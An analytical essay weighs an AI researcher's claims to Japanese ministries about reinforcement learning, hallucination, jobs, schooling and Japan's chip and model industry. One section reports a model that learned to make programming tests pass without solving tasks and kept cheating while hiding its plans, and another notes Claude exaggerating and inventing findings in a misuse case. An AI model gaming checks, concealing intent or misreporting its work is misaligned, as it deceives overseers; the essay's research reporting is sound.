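Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that a model given many attempts also makes many lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model can reach the right one through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied problems. The trained model solved some tasks that its base model failed regardless of the number of attempts.

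Charlie Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the most useful answer. They built artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what a model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning added real ability when the problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when they were far beyond it. This fits the group scoring described above, where the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. Reinforcement learning can still add a lot of ability in small steps, because each success may bring a harder problem within reach. Imai seems right that the method can create ability, though how much depends on what the base model has already learned.

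The evidence for his account of the "aha moment" is weaker. He told the Finance Ministry that during this training a model suddenly outputs "wait, wait, I've got it", and that its ability to think suddenly improves. DeepSeek published an example in which R1-Zero broke off to re-examine its solution. But Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar self-reflection in the base model before any reinforcement learning. Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million reasoning traces from other models. Changes of approach mid-answer were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom made the answer more accurate. Stopping to check may still help in particular cases, but the phrase is poor evidence of a sudden gain in ability.

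### Whether it is the last piece

On his slide, Imai promises an "age of scaling" for reinforcement learning. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) tested how performance changes with added compute, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Better training recipes raised the ceiling, but adding compute to the same recipe eventually stopped helping.

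A bigger difficulty is where the rewards come from. A program can easily check a mathematical answer, but not a business strategy. Longer tasks make the problem worse, because a single right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the work took. In 2026, METR and Epoch AI found weak results on office and research work, as one would expect if progress depends on checkable answers. Developers can use people or other models as graders, but then the system learns to satisfy a grader that may be wrong.

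In his slides, Imai doesn't answer LeCun's doubt that today's language models can reach AGI. LeCun thinks an intelligent system has to predict the consequences of its actions in the physical world and use those predictions to plan. He has long described reinforcement learning as the cherry on a cake made mostly of self-supervised learning, and has urged researchers to use as little of it as possible because it needs so many trials. Reinforcement learning's successes in mathematics since 2024 count against his low opinion of it, but they don't address his argument about the physical world.

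Sutton makes the opposite objection in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh began by asking whether language models are a dead end. Sutton argued that they imitate what people say and have no goal in the world against which their output could be judged right or wrong. He wants systems that learn continually from their own experience. For Sutton, then, reinforcement learning should be the foundation, and it is a mistake to add it to a finished model of human text.

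Imai's later enthusiasm for world models is another reason to doubt the slogan, because his definition of AGI includes physical work. If robots need world models, reinforcement learning on language models was at most the last piece needed for work on a computer.

### What he says about risk

Imai himself names several dangers, mostly errors and misuse. He told the Education Ministry's panel in 2024 that researchers had found no way to overcome hallucination, or false output, completely. He added, with a question mark, that this might be impossible because of how language models work. He also warned that pupils could form false beliefs from unintended fabrications in AI output, and suggested using AI in areas where factual accuracy matters less.

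The Education Ministry probably drew on his point about hallucination. Its September 2024 summary of the panel's discussions lists the same weaknesses as his slide, in the same order. However, the summary doesn't name the speakers, and Adobe, Google and Microsoft's Japanese arm presented at the same hearing, according to the agenda, MEXT's *初等中等教育段階における生成AIの利活用に関する検討会議 第2回 議事次第* (2024). The officials left out his word "completely" and wrote that no way of preventing hallucination had been found. That is a stronger claim than his, since developers can reduce the errors without eliminating them.

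Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. They blamed training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Under a simple right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. Reinforcement learning, which Imai calls the last piece, may therefore worsen a weakness he had already identified.

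In June 2025 Imai added long-running, accurate cyber espionage to his list of what AI agents would become able to do, along with information warfare and fakery on a scale too large for people to monitor. The list also included automated office work and Nobel-level research. He proposed no defence against the harmful abilities. The espionage forecast partly came true within months. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic also said that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the espionage was not yet as accurate as Imai had forecast.

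The most alarming statements in Imai's slides are quotations. He quotes Hinton as saying that AI may eventually manipulate and try to control people, and that humanity stands at a fork in history. Imai doesn't say whether he agrees. His rule that researchers' predictions almost always come true, taken literally, would make Hinton's warning almost certain, but Imai doesn't draw that conclusion, and Hinton said only that this might happen.

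Imai also quotes selectively. Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI that is smarter than people, calls such control an unsolved technical problem in his essay. Imai uses the essay only for its forecast that AI will soon do AI research and accelerate its own progress. He says this loop is beginning, citing AlphaEvolve, but does not comment on its dangers.

Imai doesn't give his own view in either ministry deck on whether people could lose control of AI or how governments should regulate it. He comes closest in the 2024 slides, where he says that results will depend on the user's ability "as long as AI is a tool that people use", but he doesn't discuss what would follow if it stopped being one. This doesn't show that he is unconcerned, since the ministries had asked him about education and the economy. Hinton's words in these slides aren't evidence of Imai's own opinion.

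### Models that learn to please the grader

Imai treats alignment as an early use of reinforcement learning, before it was used to improve models' core abilities. But training for ability also creates alignment problems, because it reinforces whatever earns the reward, including cheating. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to make programming tests pass without solving the task. When the researchers penalised it for writing about such plans in its reasoning, it often kept cheating without mentioning the plans.

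A model could also learn a general habit of working out what its grader will reward and producing that. More varied training could strengthen this habit, because it raises the model's score on every kind of task, while a trick that works on only one kind gains little. Developers may find ways to prevent this. The possibility matters for Imai's argument because automating most human work would require training on a great variety of tasks.

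Better grading would help, and Imai counts judging the value of AI's output among the jobs AI can't replace. But he also wants what he calls AI-native environments, workplaces rebuilt so that AI can finish a job without a person stepping in. He hasn't explained who would judge the output there.

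## Jobs, creative work, schools and Japan's place in AI

In 2024 Imai expected people to stay employed because AI's output would need checking. By 2026 he was telling officials that AI was taking jobs from junior staff but not from senior staff. The best study of American payrolls supports that pattern, but it doesn't justify his certainty that AI is the cause. His claims about schools are better supported than his claims about Japan's chances of building leading AI models.

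### From office work to junior jobs

In his 2024 careers interview, Imai said that AI would affect almost all office work but would not simply take it over. Somebody has to tell the AI what to do, a specialist has to check its output because it produces falsehoods that are hard to spot, and only a person can take responsibility for the work. He thought AI would let almost anyone achieve 60 to 80% of what a job requires, so workers would stand out for their character and their skill in dealing with people.

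These reasons protect some jobs, but not necessarily many, because one manager could instruct, check and answer for ten AI agents in place of ten employees. Imai has moved towards this view. In June 2025 he told the Finance Ministry that agents would automate most work done entirely on a computer, giving people more leisure but also forcing the country to confront unemployment. In his 2026 MAFF slides, he checks three years of predictions against what happened and concludes that AI has taken jobs.

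In those slides, Imai also says that AI will affect 80% of occupations, and that in a fifth of those it may replace more than half the work. He dates the research to 2023 without naming it, but the figures almost certainly come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. About 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least 10% of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% had jobs in which at least half were.

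Imai refers to occupations instead of workers, and to work being replaced instead of done faster. He also takes a fifth of the 80%, which gives 16%, but the 19% is a share of all workers. Treating faster work as replaced work is the most important change, because a translator who works twice as fast may lose half her hours or take on twice as many clients, and Eloundou and colleagues did not try to predict which.

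He also overstates a 2025 study by Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford. They asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations which tasks they wanted AI agents to do, and 52 AI specialists which tasks agents could do. Workers wanted automation for 46% of the 844 tasks. Imai says that AI is now concentrated in the "red light zone", the tasks that agents can do but workers don't want automated. But when the researchers matched tasks to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, only 41% of the matches were with tasks workers didn't want automated, and these included tasks that agents do badly as well as those in the red light zone. Start-ups' plans are also weak evidence of how employers use AI.

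### The payroll study

Imai's claim about juniors comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers, and ranked occupations by exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% among people aged 22 to 25 and rose by 6 to 9% among older workers.

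A struggling company might hire fewer young people for reasons unrelated to AI, so the economists also compared groups of workers within the same company in the same month. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, a figure they revised to 16% that November. These percentages measure the gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

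The timing is consistent with other causes. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and advertisements for software jobs were already falling before ChatGPT came out that November. Comparing workers within a company doesn't correct for a slump that affects only its programmers. But the pattern remained when the economists excluded technology companies and computer occupations, so a slump in software can't easily explain all of it.

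Other researchers have found less effect on jobs. Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab, found no discernible disruption in the mix of American occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, though such a broad measure could easily miss a fall in employment among people in their early twenties. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 2%. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI. They estimated that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often, but the result was barely statistically significant.

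AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans in some jobs exposed to it. Imai says flatly that AI is taking jobs, which goes further than this evidence, particularly for a Japanese audience, since none of the data come from Japan.

### Whether tacit knowledge protects seniors

Imai thinks seniors are safer because their work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, while juniors do work that is easy to put into words. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest the same explanation but don't measure tacit knowledge. They also found that experience didn't protect everyone. In occupations with few university graduates, employment in exposed jobs lagged for workers up to the age of 40, which fits the explanation badly.

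AI can also pick up tacit knowledge from records of people's work. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support staff whose company introduced an AI assistant trained on past conversations. With it, staff resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices improved the most, apparently because the assistant passed on the habits of the best staff. A senior employee whose work leaves a detailed record may therefore be less safe than Imai implies.

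A more ordinary explanation is that companies find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) followed 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell at those that adopted AI, mainly because they recruited less. If this is the main reason, senior workers are protected mostly because they already have jobs. The explanation would also apply strongly in Japan, where dismissal is difficult and large companies recruit graduates in annual batches to train them. Companies that stop training juniors will eventually run short of the specialists Imai wants to check AI's output, a problem he doesn't mention in his slides.

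Japan's shortage of workers could offset some of this. According to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) ("The current state of AI policy"), the working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about 15 million in 30 years. The same slides estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equal to about 12 million workers. But many of the shortages are in care, construction and farming. Imai himself says AI has made limited inroads in these fields, and graduates who can't find office work can't easily move into them.

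### Whether human authorship gains value

Creative workers were the most reluctant group in Shao and colleagues' survey, favouring automation for only 17% of tasks in art, design and media. Imai thinks generative AI affects them particularly strongly. But he thinks human work may become more valuable, because experiments have found that people value the fact that a person made something.

He doesn't name the experiments, but several fit. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. Participants identified the source 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers then asked another 696 people to rate poems. Readers who believed an AI had written a poem rated it lower, whoever the real author was, while readers who were told nothing about authorship preferred the AI's poems.

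However, readers who rate a story lower because AI wrote it may still spend as much on it. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson (2025) gave more than 650 people the opening of a short story by ChatGPT and told half of them that a human had written it. Those who knew AI had written it rated the story lower, but they gave up just as much money and time to read the ending. Almost 40% of participants later said they would have paid less for a story by AI. This is a serious problem for Imai's argument because it suggests people overstate how much human authorship affects what they buy.

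Evidence from freelance work supports the same conclusion. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2023) found that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing, got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less per month. The most highly rated freelancers did no better than the rest, which also counts against the idea that skill protects people.

Imai has held public conversations with the novelists Toh EnJoe, for Forbes JAPAN, and Rie Kudan. Kudan's career is a useful test of the claim about authorship. In January 2024 she won the Akutagawa Prize, a leading Japanese literary award, for a novel in which characters talk to a chatbot. She then said that about 5% of the novel was AI-generated text, and the remark made news. In *わたしの「AI観」* (2024) ("My view of AI"), a magazine feature, she said that one difference between people and AI is desire,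 and that she, at least, wants to express herself. In 2025 the magazine *Kōkoku* published a story of hers for which she had asked AI to write about 95% of the text.

A known author can apparently have AI do most of the writing and still attract readers, who may care more about whose story it is than who wrote the text. Human authorship could therefore become more valuable for novelists with a following, but it is much less likely to help people who write product descriptions or draw stock illustrations, because buyers seldom know their names.

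### Basic knowledge before lessons in AI

Imai thinks pupils should first master what they are taught in compulsory schooling, which ends at 15 in Japan, and need only minimal AI literacy on top. In August 2024, he told the Education Ministry's panel that he couldn't agree with people who want schools to put learning to use AI ahead of traditional subjects. They argue that jobs will be taken by people who master AI rather than by AI itself.

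His reason is that generative AI works better for some users than for others. An image-recognition system performs the same for a schoolchild as for an AI researcher, but a chatbot's usefulness depends on what its user can ask and check. Children also need ordinary school knowledge before they can become specialists or notice problems worth solving. He suggested a classroom demonstration in which pupils use AI at the start and end of a topic and find that they solve problems better with it once they know the subject.

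This seems to conflict with his claim that AI will make most differences in ability unimportant. He could reconcile the two by saying that AI raises everyone to a passable standard, while knowledge still determines who does better than that. The evidence on whether AI narrows gaps in ability is mixed. Novices gained most in the customer-support study, but Nicholas Otis and colleagues found that AI advice helped stronger Kenyan entrepreneurs and harmed weaker ones. The Kenyan case is closer to what Imai has in mind, because business owners have to judge which advice fits, while customer support consists largely of familiar problems.

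A trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) supports his caution. It involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in mathematics practice than those without AI. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. A second version gave hints, prepared with teachers, rather than answers. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm, but didn't improve exam results.

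Adults can have the same trouble. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), at Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who had it write the code.

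AI can also teach well. In a trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as in an active classroom lesson, and in less time. Imai would probably welcome this, since he expected AI to help pupils whose teachers lack time for them. None of these trials compares his order of teaching with the reverse, but they do show that getting answers from AI is a poor substitute for learning the subject, which is the main claim his argument depends on.

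### Open models and Japan's starting line

Imai told the Finance Ministry that until 2024 Japan had not even reached the starting line in generative AI. Leading developers had nearly 100 times as many GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and he compared Japan's position to fighting warplanes with bamboo spears. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $67.2 billion in the United States and $0.7 billion in Japan, according to the Cabinet Office's outline of its AI bill.

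Imai thought two developments had put Japan in a position to compete in AI. Gains from ever larger training runs were slowing, and DeepSeek had published its methods and a model as good as OpenAI's o1 that anyone could adapt and sell. He thought Japan could now use the engineering skill and culture behind its cars, appliances and games.

Open models do give Japanese companies a starting point. Tokyo-based CyberAgent released a Japanese version of one of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models within about a week of R1's release. Rakuten's 700-billion-parameter model of March 2026, which the company promoted as Japan's largest, also builds on a DeepSeek model. But being able to adapt a model doesn't mean a company can build the next one. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

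Imai also relies on shrinking models, and here his source is sound. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University defined a model's capability density as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same scores / parameters the model actually has

The best density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about twelvefold in a year (2^(12/3.3) ≈ 12). This makes his forecast for farming plausible, because a harvesting machine that only has to recognise ripe tomatoes can use a small, cheap model that runs on the machine.

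Smaller models don't help Japan catch the leaders, however, because the leaders can use the same improvements and still spend more. The Cabinet Office expects AI-related investment in Japan, such as data centres, to grow from ¥0.4 trillion in 2024 to ¥1.2 trillion (about $8 billion) in 2029. In February 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $175 to $185 billion that year, mostly on servers and data centres. If performance depends on what a developer can pay, as Imai thinks it may, Japan is ready to compete in using and adapting AI, but not in building the best models. Matsuo Lab slides on the Cabinet Secretariat's website also say that Japanese language models fall short of world scale.

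The government supports both routes. The industry ministry's *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* ("Securing Japan's AI competitiveness, and AI safety", 2025) describes a programme called GENIAC, which helps developers obtain computing power and data. It also warns that relying entirely on foreign AI could widen Japan's deficit in digital services, which reached ¥6.7 trillion in 2024. The Cabinet Office and industry ministry's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), a February briefing for a working group on AI and chips, says that competition is shifting from scale to the use of data from factories, hospitals and other workplaces, which is close to Imai's argument.

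### The Rapidus bill

In April 2025, Imai testified in the Diet about a much more expensive bet, state support for Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to mass-produce advanced two-nanometre chips from 2027. Jiji Press's *ラピダスに追加支援8025億円 半導体支援で25年度* (2025) reported just before the hearing that the state had raised its maximum support to ¥1.72 trillion, of the roughly ¥5 trillion the company needed to reach mass production. The bill let a government agency invest in the chosen chipmaker and guarantee its debts. Imai's slides list his testimony but not what he argued.

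The government's reasoning differs from his argument about DeepSeek. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act for Partially Amending the Act on Facilitation* justifies the law by citing the large increase in computation that generative AI requires. Cheap models could still increase demand for computation, because people would use them more.

The state invested ¥100 billion in Rapidus in February 2026 and private companies invested ¥167.6 billion, more than the ¥130 billion planned, according to *第8回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), the papers of an industry ministry committee on chip policy. But a chip factory in Japan doesn't give Japanese AI developers the money to buy its chips. According to the Matsuo Lab slides, Japan has also lacked a strategy for creating customers for its chip factories.

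### AI-native environments

A shortage of chips alone can't explain Japan's slow adoption of AI. In the survey behind the Cabinet Office's outline, 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States, although ChatGPT was available in both countries. Among companies, the figures were 47% in Japan and 85% in the United States.

Imai sees surroundings designed for people as an obstacle to AI and robots. Engineers have to build human-shaped robots to cope with stairs and doors, language models have trouble reading PDFs and charts, and many office procedures stop until a person steps in. He wants to rebuild all of these as AI-native environments, and told the agriculture ministry that this would do more good than clumsily chasing the latest AI. He suggested starting with physical farm work and agricultural paperwork, and reviewing rules that cause bottlenecks whatever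 the technology. He also said farmers should tell developers what they would buy, because Japan has plenty of data but developers need to believe that a model trained on it will make money.

The history of electricity supports him. The economist Paul David described in 1990 how American factories at first gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. Productivity rose strongly in the 1920s, after owners had fitted machines with their own motors and rearranged the buildings around them.

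Imai's AGI forecast makes the expensive part of the proposal harder to justify. AI that can do everything a human can would be able to climb stairs, open doors and read PDFs. If it arrives around 2030, a farm that rebuilds its sheds for today's robots may get only a few years' benefit. Rebuilding makes the most sense if he is wrong about the date, or if capable robots stay expensive long after they become possible. Making subsidy forms readable by software is worthwhile either way, since it costs little and helps even farmers who never use AI.
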